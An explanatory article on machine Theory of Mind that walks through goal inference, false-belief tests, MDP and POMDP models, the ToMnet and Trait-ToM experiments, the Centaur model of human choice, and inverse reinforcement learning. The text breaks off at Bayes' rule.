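# Machine Theory of Mind: inferring other agents' goals with neural networks and inverse reinforcement learning

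## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Machine Theory of Mind is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that can infer what another agent wants, believes and will do next from its behaviour. The other agent may be a person, a robot or a program in a simulated world. The name comes from psychology, where Theory of Mind means the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. This ability has practical uses in machines. Langley and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, give the example of a driver who sees a child on one side of the road and an ice cream truck on the other, and slows down because the child may run across. They point out that an autonomous car that cannot infer the child's intentions may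 not treat the scene as a hazard.

Two roles recur in this research. The observer does the inferring, and the actor is the agent whose behaviour the observer watches.

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, use an everyday example to introduce most of the concepts needed here. Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning he saw it in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace, who knows about the move, expects him to walk north at lunchtime and be disappointed. Harold believes the truck is in the north lot because he saw it there, and he desires Lebanese food. This belief and desire together produce an intention, the plan he commits himself to, which leads to an action, the walk north. Finding the truck gone then causes an emotion, disappointment.

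Inferring a goal means reasoning backwards from behaviour to the mind behind it, whereas Grace reasons forwards from Harold's mind to his behaviour. A stranger who sees Harold crossing to the north lot has only the walk to go on, and must ask which wants and beliefs would send a person there. Harold may want lunch and be wrong about the truck, or he may have left his car there. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem ill-posed because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and outside a simulation nobody has the true answers to check against. People cope by keeping several explanations open. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) gives the example of a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. She may have lost track of time, got the date wrong, or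 gone to the coffee shop's other branch, next to her office. A sensible observer weighs each explanation by how well it fits instead of stopping at the first one that works.

### The chimpanzee and the marble

Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in a paper on whether the chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

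Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched four 30-second videotapes of a human in a cage struggling to get at bananas that were out of reach overhead, outside the bars, or behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem where the human had to take heavy cement blocks out of the box before moving it.

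The chimpanzee was not simply matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, since every object appeared in every scene. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence, having often reached and climbed for things herself. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there, in which case her choice should not depend on who the actor is. Premack and Woodruff favoured a third explanation, that she took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They admitted that this first experiment could not decide between these explanations. They also allowed that association probably explains choices in highly familiar situations, but thought that theory of mind takes over in novel ones. Much of the later argument about machines is likewise over whether they infer goals or rely on learned associations.

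Psychologists soon wanted a test that was harder to pass by association or by simply knowing the facts, and the false-belief task became the usual choice. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes its best-known form. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The right answer is the basket. Because the marble has been moved, a child who ignores Sally's mind and reports where the marble really is will get the answer wrong. The same child would have passed if Sally's belief had been true.

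Leslie (1994) concluded from numerous studies that children can do this at about age four. They begin to understand desire much earlier, at 14 to 18 months according to Langley and colleagues.

Neither passing nor failing the false-belief task is conclusive. A child may fail because the story is hard to follow, so Debbie Zaitchik introduced a control in 1990, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child must say where the ball is in the picture. The control has a similar structure to the original task, but with an out-of-date photograph in place of an out-of-date belief.

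An observer might pass a prediction test without understanding what causes the behaviour. Ho and colleagues observe that Grace could predict Harold's behaviour with a rule learned from experience: when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the food truck. The rule mentions wanting and seeing but doesn't explain how they cause his actions. It wouldn't help Grace predict what Harold would do if he found a gorilla or his grandmother at the north lot, because nothing similar happened at his past lunches.

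### States, actions and rewards

To give such problems to a machine, researchers mostly write them as Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four things:

- $S$, a set of states. A state is one way the world could be, such as Harold at his desk and the truck in the south lot.
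- $A$, a set of actions, such as a step in each direction.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$, the reward function, a number for how much the agent gains at once by taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The "Markov" in Markov decision process means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the recorded sequence of states and actions, $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$, that results from following it.

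An agent that planned only for the next step would never cross a car park for lunch, so the model adds up rewards over time, multiplying a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It has the same effect as a chance of $1-\gamma$, at every step, that the whole thing ends there. The value of a state, for an agent that chooses as well as possible, is then

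$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big).$$

In words, the agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose the Lebanese truck is worth 10 to Harold and is three steps away, while a sandwich cart is worth 8 and is one step away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the truck's discounted value is 7.29 and the cart's is 7.2, so he walks on to the truck. With $\gamma=0.8$, the values are 5.12 and 6.4, so he stops for a sandwich. An observer who sees him stop cannot tell from that alone whether he prefers sandwiches or is impatient.

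An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Harold does not. The model for his case is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent can no longer act on the state itself, so it acts on a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it revises these by

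$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state after the action, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares without knowing which, and tries to move east twice without seeing the goal.

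| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent's first move had a one-third chance of reaching the goal. The agent did not see the goal, so it sets that probability to zero and scales up the rest. After the second move, it is fairly confident that it is at the far end. In this notation, a false belief is a belief state that puts most of its weight on a state other than the real one, as Harold's does on the north lot.

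The standard POMDP treats the reward as part of the problem to be solved. This is awkward when observing many actors, because two people in the same car park may want different things and see different amounts of it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates the world from the actors. The world consists only of states, actions and transitions, $(S,A,T)$. Each actor $i$ has its own possible observations $\Omega_i$, a function $\omega_i$ that determines what it observes in each state, a reward function $R_i$, a discount factor $\gamma_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$, which need not be a good one. In the paper's experiments, the observer is given the full trajectory but none of these five components. The observer may well have more information about the world than the actor has, like a child watching Sally in the Sally-Anne test.

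The everyday meaning of these symbols is not fully settled. Jara-Ettinger notes that different researchers have read the reward function as a goal, a desire and a context-specific intention. It helps to distinguish goals from desires. The reward function usually represents desires, such as Harold's liking for Lebanese food, which he has on most days. A goal is the outcome he is pursuing in the present episode, which today is to reach the truck.

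### Predicting, naming the goal, attributing a mind

"Inferring what an agent is up to" can mean any of three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The least demanding task is to predict the next action by estimating the probability of each action given the current state and the behaviour observed so far. This may not require attributing mental states to the other agent. Povinelli and Vonk, in *Chimpanzee minds*, suggest that a chimpanzee can group pursed lips and bristling hair as a "threat display", learn that charging and hitting tend to follow, and get out of the way. Whether the chimpanzee also thinks the other animal is angry, or wants anything, is a separate question.

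Naming the goal of a behaviour means saying which outcome it is directed at. This need not involve attributing a desire, as Csibra and Gergely show in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "to get to the other side" mentions only an outcome in the world, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions the chicken's mental state. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra propose that one-year-olds give only the first kind of answer. On their account, infants relate the action, the end state and the obstacles, all of which they can find in the scene, by assuming that actions reach their ends by the most efficient means available. Gergely and Csibra argue that the same assumption later guides inferences about mental states. If they are right, a system can be good at inferring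 goals without having a Theory of Mind in the full sense.

Inferring an agent's goal is also different from predicting its next action. Suppose Harold is crossing a square car park to the far corner, and he can step north or east without lengthening his route. An observer who is certain of his destination still cannot tell which step he will take next. Another observer, who has noticed that he always goes north first, can predict the step without knowing where he is going.

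The most demanding task is to attribute the mental states that produced the behaviour. Doering and colleagues built a simulated town with 24 places to visit, in six categories. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and a set of beliefs about which places are open. Preferences determine the category, preferences and beliefs together determine the destination within it, and the destination determines the route. Two pedestrians in such a town might walk to the same café for different reasons. One likes it best, while the other prefers the café next door but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who names the café as the goal is right about both. But if both learn that the place next door is open, only the second has a reason to change course. To predict that, the observer must infer beliefs and desires separately. The task also includes attributing emotions, since Grace's expectation that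 Harold will be disappointed depends on what he wanted and what he thought he would find.

### Three views of how a machine should do it

Rabinowitz and colleagues hold that the observer should learn to predict from data. They trained a neural network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many actors without building in a model of how actors choose. Other researchers assume that the actor chooses more or less rationally, and they infer the desires that would explain the behaviour. They often assume Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Langley and colleagues want a fuller model of the mind that includes "hot" (social and emotional) processes as well as "cold" ones.

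The second view includes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The reward function represents what the actor wants. IRL therefore avoids critics' objection that machine Theory of Mind predicts future behaviour directly from past behaviour, without representing any belief, desire or emotion, though the objection is fair to direct mappings. Critics can still object that IRL in this original form has no variable for emotion and cannot represent Harold's mistake about the truck, because it assumes optimal behaviour in a fully observable world.

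## Learning to predict other agents from their past behaviour

Rabinowitz and colleagues start from the observation that people predict one another well while knowing almost nothing about one another's brains. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they judge an observer's understanding of an actor by how much it helps with prediction and planning, rather than by how closely it matches the actor's internal workings.

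Rather than give the observer a ready-made theory of how actors choose, Rabinowitz and colleagues would have it learn from examples what actors are like, including how far they fall short of the best choice. Designers who write such a theory by hand, as in inverse reinforcement learning, usually assume that the actor plans rationally apart from some noise. Real actors also have blind spots, bad habits and mistaken beliefs, and the designer has to anticipate each of these. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect this to become unmanageable as actors and their tasks grow more complex.

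An observer also has to predict quickly enough to keep up with the actor it is watching. Classical algorithms for inferring rewards do a lot of computation for every new actor, whereas a neural network does most of its computation during training and can then make a prediction in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference.

### How ToMnet works

In each training example, ToMnet receives a few past episodes of one actor, without a name or label, and has to predict what that actor will do in a new maze. The actor changes from one example to the next, so memorising individuals is of little use. The network does best by learning to predict unfamiliar actors from little evidence, which is meta-learning, or learning to learn.

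The network stores what it has learned about actors in general in its weights, and what it has learned about a particular actor in an embedding, a list of numbers it computes from that actor's behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to the prior in Bayesian statistics, which is what an observer expects before seeing the actor do anything, and the embedding to the posterior, which is what the observer expects afterwards.

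The network has three parts. The character net reads the actor's past episodes. It turns each trajectory $\tau_{ij}$ (actor $i$, episode $j$) into a list of numbers and adds up the lists:

$$e_{\text{char},i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij}).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. In most of the experiments, it represents each time step as a small picture of the maze, with separate layers for the walls, each kind of object and the actor. It copies the action onto every square. A second stage processes the pictures in order and produces a list of two or eight numbers for each episode. The embedding is the sum of these lists, so the network can take any number of past episodes, and the embedding is zero when there are none.

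The mental state net reads the current episode $k$ up to the step before the prediction, together with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental},i}=g_\phi\big([\tau_{ik}]_{0:t-1},\,e_{\text{char},i}\big).$$

Its output keeps the layout of the maze, with 32 numbers for each square, so it can hold information about particular places. In Harold's case, the character embedding would summarise his past lunches and the mental state embedding would summarise his walk so far today.

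Finally, the prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state $s_t$ and estimates the actor's policy, $\hat\pi(a\mid s_t,e_{\text{char}},e_{\text{mental}})$. All three parts are trained together on the errors in the final predictions. ToMnet is a direct mapping in the sense that the embeddings have no training targets of their own and, despite the name "mental state net", none of their numbers is designed to represent a belief or a desire.

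The next action is only one of three things that ToMnet predicts. Another is which objects the actor will have consumed by the end of the episode, which comes close to naming its goal. The third is the successor representation, a map of where the actor will spend its time, with more weight on the near future:

$$M_\gamma(s)=\frac{\sum_{d=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{d}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+d}=s]}{\sum_{d=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{d}}.$$

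Here $d$ counts steps ahead of the present step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The term in square brackets is 1 when the actor is in state $s$ at that step and 0 otherwise, and the denominator makes the values sum to one. If an actor passes through squares A, B and C and then stops, the squares get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 with $\gamma=0.5$, and about a third each with $\gamma=0.99$. Rabinowitz and colleagues used discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so the network had to predict both the next few steps and the whole route.

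For each target, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened, or the equivalent for a whole map. The loss is small when that probability is high and very large when it is close to zero. In every experiment except the first, training took two million batches of 16 examples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists this need for data among the drawbacks of the approach.

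### Random agents as a test of inference

The first experiment used actors with no goals. Each actor chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, regardless of its position. The experiment tested whether the network would draw the right conclusion from a small sample of behaviour, and with actors this simple, one can calculate the right conclusion exactly.

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each actor's action probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ determines how uneven the lists are. With $\alpha=0.01$, nearly every actor takes the same action almost every time, while with $\alpha=3$, most actors mix their actions. They sampled 1,000 actors from a population with a given $\alpha$, gave ToMnet between zero and ten single actions by one of them, and had it predict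 that actor's first action in a new maze.

For an observer who knows $\alpha$ and has seen $n$ lefts among $N$ actions, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{left next})=\frac{n+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}.$$

The prior has the same effect as having already seen each of the five actions $\alpha$ times. When $\alpha=3$, this amounts to fifteen imaginary observations, so seeing the agent move left once raises the probability of left only from 0.2 to $4/16=0.25$. When $\alpha=0.01$, the imaginary observations total only 0.05, and the same move raises the probability to $1.01/1.05\approx0.96$.

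| Observed so far | Population with $\alpha=0.01$ | Population with $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Five lefts and nothing else | 0.99 | 0.40 |

ToMnet's predictions closely followed these values, although the network was never given the formula or the value of $\alpha$. Copying the observed action or counting frequencies could not have produced them, since either rule would give left a probability of 1 after a single left in both populations. To predict 0.96 for one population and 0.25 for the other from the same observation, the network must have learned in training how much one action reveals about an actor from each population. This knowledge plays the role of a prior in Bayesian inference.

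A network tested on actors from a population it had not trained on made worse predictions, as a Bayesian with the wrong prior would. Another network trained on a mixture of the two populations, which requires inferring both what kind of actor it is observing and how that individual behaves. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and the actor's first action is left. Both kinds go left first one time in five on average, so this action doesn't help distinguish them. If the second action is also left, the probability that the actor is near-deterministic rises to about 79%. If it is up, the probability falls to about 5%. ToMnet learned to adjust its expectations in this way too.

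Rabinowitz and colleagues say this result is unsurprising. An observer minimises its average loss by predicting with the Bayesian probabilities, so a flexible network with enough training should approximate those probabilities. The network's predictions agree with Bayesian inference on the populations tested, but this agreement does not show what computation inside the network produces those predictions.

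### Inferring goals without a reward function

The next actors, unlike the previous ones, had goals. They moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares containing four coloured objects and up to four walls, and an episode ended when the actor consumed an object. Each actor had its own rewards between 0 and 1 for the four objects, drawn so that usually only one was worth much. It also lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The actors could see the whole maze and planned perfectly.

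After receiving one complete episode, ToMnet could predict the actor's next move, the object it would consume and its route in a new maze. In a harder version, the network received only a single state and action from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more of these state-action pairs, but were sensible even with none. It predicted that actors would leave the corners, and that an actor walled in with a single object would consume it whatever its preferences, because that would end the episode and avoid the penalty for further moves.

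ToMnet has no component designed to represent reward. When its designers limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted them, actors with the same favourite object lay close together, even when the network had to predict only the next action. Knowing the favourite object helped predict moves, so the network learned to encode it. This is the paper's best evidence that learning to predict behaviour can produce something like a representation of desire without a designer building one in.

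Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the actors a penalty of 0.5 per step. No object is worth more than 1, so two steps cancel the value of even the best one, and these actors generally went for whatever was nearest. An actor that walks a long way to an orange object must like orange, and after one such episode ToMnet predicted that it would seek out orange from anywhere in the next maze. An actor that takes a nearby green object may like green or may have the 0.5 penalty, and ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again.

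### Actors that are neural networks themselves

Perfect planners are easy to describe by hand, so a learned observer should have its main advantage with other kinds of agents. The third set of experiments used actors trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy by trial and error. These actors were competent but had quirks that nobody had designed. Their task was to reach a subgoal, marked by a star, and then consume a preferred object.

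ToMnet's designers used three kinds of actor. Blind actors could not see the maze and had only a memory of their own actions and rewards. Others saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory. The third kind had both the window and a memory. The designers trained ToMnet on 120 of these actors and tested it on another 120, but each set contained only 30 separately trained networks. They made four actors out of each network by relabelling the objects in its input, which changed the object it preferred.

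Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions of ToMnet without the character net, without the mental state net, and without either, to find out what each part contributed. They also gave the complete version the character embedding of the wrong actor. These are the average losses on the new actors, where lower is better.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
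|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with another actor's character | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

A loss of 1.12 on the next action means that the model typically assigned a probability of 0.33 to the action the actor took, and a loss of 0.73 means a probability of 0.48. Knowing the actor's history helped most with predicting what it would consume, as expected, since its preferences were stable. Its behaviour in the current episode mattered more for predicting its next step. When the model was given the wrong actor's character embedding, its loss was 1.69, worse than the 1.61 from guessing uniformly among five actions, so the embeddings evidently carried information specific to individuals.

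The loss on actors from the training set was 0.72, almost the same as on the new ones, so ToMnet had learned about kinds of actor and not just the 120 examples. But the new actors were of the same kinds as those in the training set, and the random-agent experiment suggests that predictions would be worse for an unfamiliar kind.

ToMnet's predicted routes differed appropriately by kind of actor. It predicted that blind actors would go straight until they hit a wall and then turn, that actors without memory would take objects as they came across them, and that actors with both sight and memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

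These embeddings were harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because two numbers were too few for good predictions and the designers could see no structure in eight. They added a penalty on the amount of information in the embedding, which pushed the network to store only what prediction required. Two of the eight numbers then encoded the kind of actor, another two encoded its preferred object, and the remaining four went unused. The plot also showed that the sighted actors without memory formed two groups, because some explored by keeping the wall on their right and others by keeping it on their left. The designers had not known about this difference, so a hand-written model of these actors would probably have left it out.

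### The Sally-Anne test in a maze

An observer that sees the whole maze could make the mistake that young children make with Sally, and predict that an actor will go to where its favourite object really is. To test for this, Rabinowitz and colleagues changed the subgoal task so that when the actor stepped on the star, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. An actor with a 5 by 5 window could see a swap only within two squares of itself. If the swap happened outside that window, the actor carried on as if the objects were still in their old places until it came close enough to notice.

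ToMnet was trained on 40 actors with sight and memory, then tested on 40 new ones. The designers steered each actor past its favourite blue object to the star, then either swapped the objects or left them in place. Actors that saw the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old position, but a swap out of view did not change their behaviour. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted the same pattern, with actors that had missed the swap returning to the old position.

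The researchers had built these scenes by hand, so they also tested swaps in ordinary mazes. They measured how much a swap changed the actor's action probabilities and ToMnet's predictions of them. The two effects were broadly similar, but the predicted effect faded gradually with distance, while the real one stopped abruptly beyond a certain distance. ToMnet also predicted that the actors would correct their course later, after discovering the change. When the population included actors with different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past episodes how far each could see.

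The designers were most surprised that these results broadly held even for a ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training, and so cannot have memorised how actors behave after one. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn to treat actors as having their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the world just by watching competent actors who see only part of it. They do not attribute this to the architecture, which they call straightforward.

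However, the pattern has a simpler explanation. The actors saw only a square window around themselves, so anything out of sight was also far away. A network could reproduce the pattern by learning, for each actor, the distance beyond which changes do not affect its next step. It could do this without attributing beliefs to the actors. Testing a change close to the actor but hidden behind a screen would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments did not include such a test.

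In the last experiment, the actors learned to report their beliefs at every step, giving the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent from the maze. ToMnet then had to predict these reports from the actors' behaviour alone. It correctly predicted that a swap would change an actor's report if the actor could see it but not otherwise, and that actors with narrower fields of view would report more false beliefs.

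The network could predict beliefs here only because it was trained on the actors' own reports, which gave a probability for every square. People do not provide such reports, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method will scale in this form. An actor's memory produced both its report and its next move, but the report did not influence the move, so predicting the report does not amount to finding the move's cause.

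### What later versions changed

Later work kept the basic design but changed the actors or how the network uses their past behaviour. ToMnet+, which Mao and colleagues include in their review, learns an actor's social preferences from how the actor interacts with several targets.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, changed how character enters the prediction. In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for everybody. In their version, Trait-ToM, a second network uses the embedding to generate the weights of the prediction net's final layers:

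$$h=\sigma\big(W_1\,f(s,e_{\text{mental}})+b_1\big),\qquad e_{\text{pred}}=W_2\,h+b_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ all depend on the actor's past behaviour and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Two actors in the same situation thus go through different prediction functions. The idea comes from psychology, where people use stable traits such as cleverness to interpret what someone is up to at the moment.

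The test was a maze in which the actor had to find a key and a door of its favourite colour. There were 32 types of actor, which differed in colour preference, in how far they could see, and in whether they searched at random or by forming guesses and checking them. When the training data included all the types, Trait-ToM identified the current intention of the guess-checking actors (to find something, go to it or pick it up) 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a ToMnet of about the same size. The two models' accuracy in predicting these actors' next action differed by one percentage point, which was less than the variation between training runs.

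In daily life an observer may meet one type of person for a while and then another, so Nguyen and colleagues also presented the types one after another. Both networks did much worse. When the random searchers came first and the guess-checkers later, Trait-ToM identified the random searchers' intentions with 47% accuracy and ToMnet with 37%. Trait-ToM did better, but a learned observer still depends heavily on the mix of actors in its training. Both networks were also trained with the true intentions as labels, so neither learned to identify intentions from movement alone.

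### Predicting people: Centaur

Apart from people's own examples, all these actors were programs in small mazes. The largest recent attempt to predict real people this way is Centaur, a language model trained by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) on psychology experiments and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Although they did not present it as a Theory of Mind, it relies on the same assumption, that a general-purpose network with enough examples of behaviour can predict what people do without a hand-built account of how they choose.

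Researchers built the Psych-101 dataset by rewriting 160 experiments as text, including gambling tasks, memory tests and planning problems. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far in the session. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training counted only errors in predicting human responses.

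Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. The scores are again average losses per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
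| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The loss of 0.44 in the first row means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

The specialised models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each new person from the earlier choices in the transcript. For the task with a third option, the specialised model kept parameters from a two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 of a random guess. So the table is good evidence that Centaur predicts well and adapts to changed tasks, but weaker evidence that the theories behind the specialised models are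 wrong.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person over a whole session, because the model is given the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In a two-option gambling task it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people do. In a planning task, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real ones did. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran their own comparison of Centaur with Llama and specialised models on both prediction and generated behaviour. They do not think Centaur is ready to stand in for human participants.

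The sharpest dispute is about whether good prediction makes Centaur a model of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one if it were in the training data, so its success with real data does not explain why people behave as they do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar criticism in its title, but calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

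In an experiment where participants had to predict other players' moves in economic games, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% of the time about artificial players with matched statistics. People had also been worse at predicting the artificial players. Centaur as trained therefore predicts some kinds of behaviour better than others, but this does not answer Orr and colleagues, whose point is about what the same method would have learned from different data.

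Centaur's range of tasks is also disputed. Orr and colleagues say that it performs only one task, predicting the next piece of text, and that people turned 160 experiments into that task. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes every Centaur experiment as the same loop, in which the model reads the text so far and adds its output to that text for the next step. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects more generally that comparing outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. It argues against functionalism, the view that what matters about a mental state is the role it plays and not what realises it. Centaur's creators appear to assume this view without defending it.

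These objections count more against Centaur as an explanation than as a predictor. Rabinowitz and colleagues were aiming for prediction, and someone who wants to know what a stranger will do next may not care whether the method contains a theory of cognition.

A predictor can also help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated each product positively. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people were deciding. In its description, people counted positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert only in a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

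The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies:

$$\Pr(A)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\big[\sigma\,w_{\text{best}}\cdot x_A+(1-\sigma)\,w_{\text{equal}}\cdot x_A\big]\Big).$$

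Here $x_A$ lists the ratings of product $A$. The weights $w_{\text{equal}}$ count all experts equally, while the weights $w_{\text{best}}$ favour the reliable ones. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the balance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose the better-rated product. This short formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. The researchers used Centaur to find where the earlier formula went wrong, but they supplied the explanation themselves and wrote it as a Boltzmann model of choice.

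## Inferring desires by inverting a model of rational choice

Binz and colleagues' formula is a small forward model that takes what a person cares about and how consistently they choose, and gives the probability of each choice. Jara-Ettinger proposes that people have a forward model of one another's minds, which they use to predict what someone will do by assuming certain beliefs and desires and simulating the choice. They also use the model in reverse to work out what someone wants, by looking for the beliefs and desires that would have led it to produce the behaviour they saw. This reverse use is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a wider sense than Ng and Russell's, because the observer infers the actor's beliefs about the world as well as its reward function.

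The forward model is a simple theory of choice. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people understand others as maximising utility, which is the reward they get minus the cost of getting it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes this as expected utility theory run in reverse, with the observer assuming that people act rationally to get what they want, given what they believe.

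### The case for a forward model

A reward function still applies in situations where nobody has yet watched the actor. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about driving. A program that retraced an expert's path along a motorway would fail because the traffic is different every time. The driver's trade-offs between speed, following distance, staying in lane and so on do carry over, so an observer that knows them can work out what the driver would do in traffic neither has met before.

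A forward model also lets the observer learn a lot from very little data. *Learning from other minds*, a critique of reinforcement learning models of social learning, argues that people draw flexible inferences from a single observation, and that a model of how they do this must include how mental states cause actions. Jara-Ettinger contrasts this with a neural network that needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning in the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. The 32 million figure matches ToMnet's two million batches of 16. However, the comparison favours IRL, because IRL gets its knowledge of how agents choose from its designer, while the network had to learn it from scratch.

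The third advantage is that one model has many uses. Jara-Ettinger lists robots that predict where pedestrians are heading, robots that choose routes that make their own goals obvious, and systems that infer a person's reward function and adopt it as their own. An observer can also learn where something valuable is by watching an actor who can see it.

### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational actor

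To run the model backwards, the observer needs a set of candidate reward functions, a prior probability $P(R)$ for each, and the probability that an actor with that reward function would have produced the observed trajectory $\tau$. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(R\mid\tau)=\frac{P(\tau\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(\tau\mid R')\,P(R')}.$$

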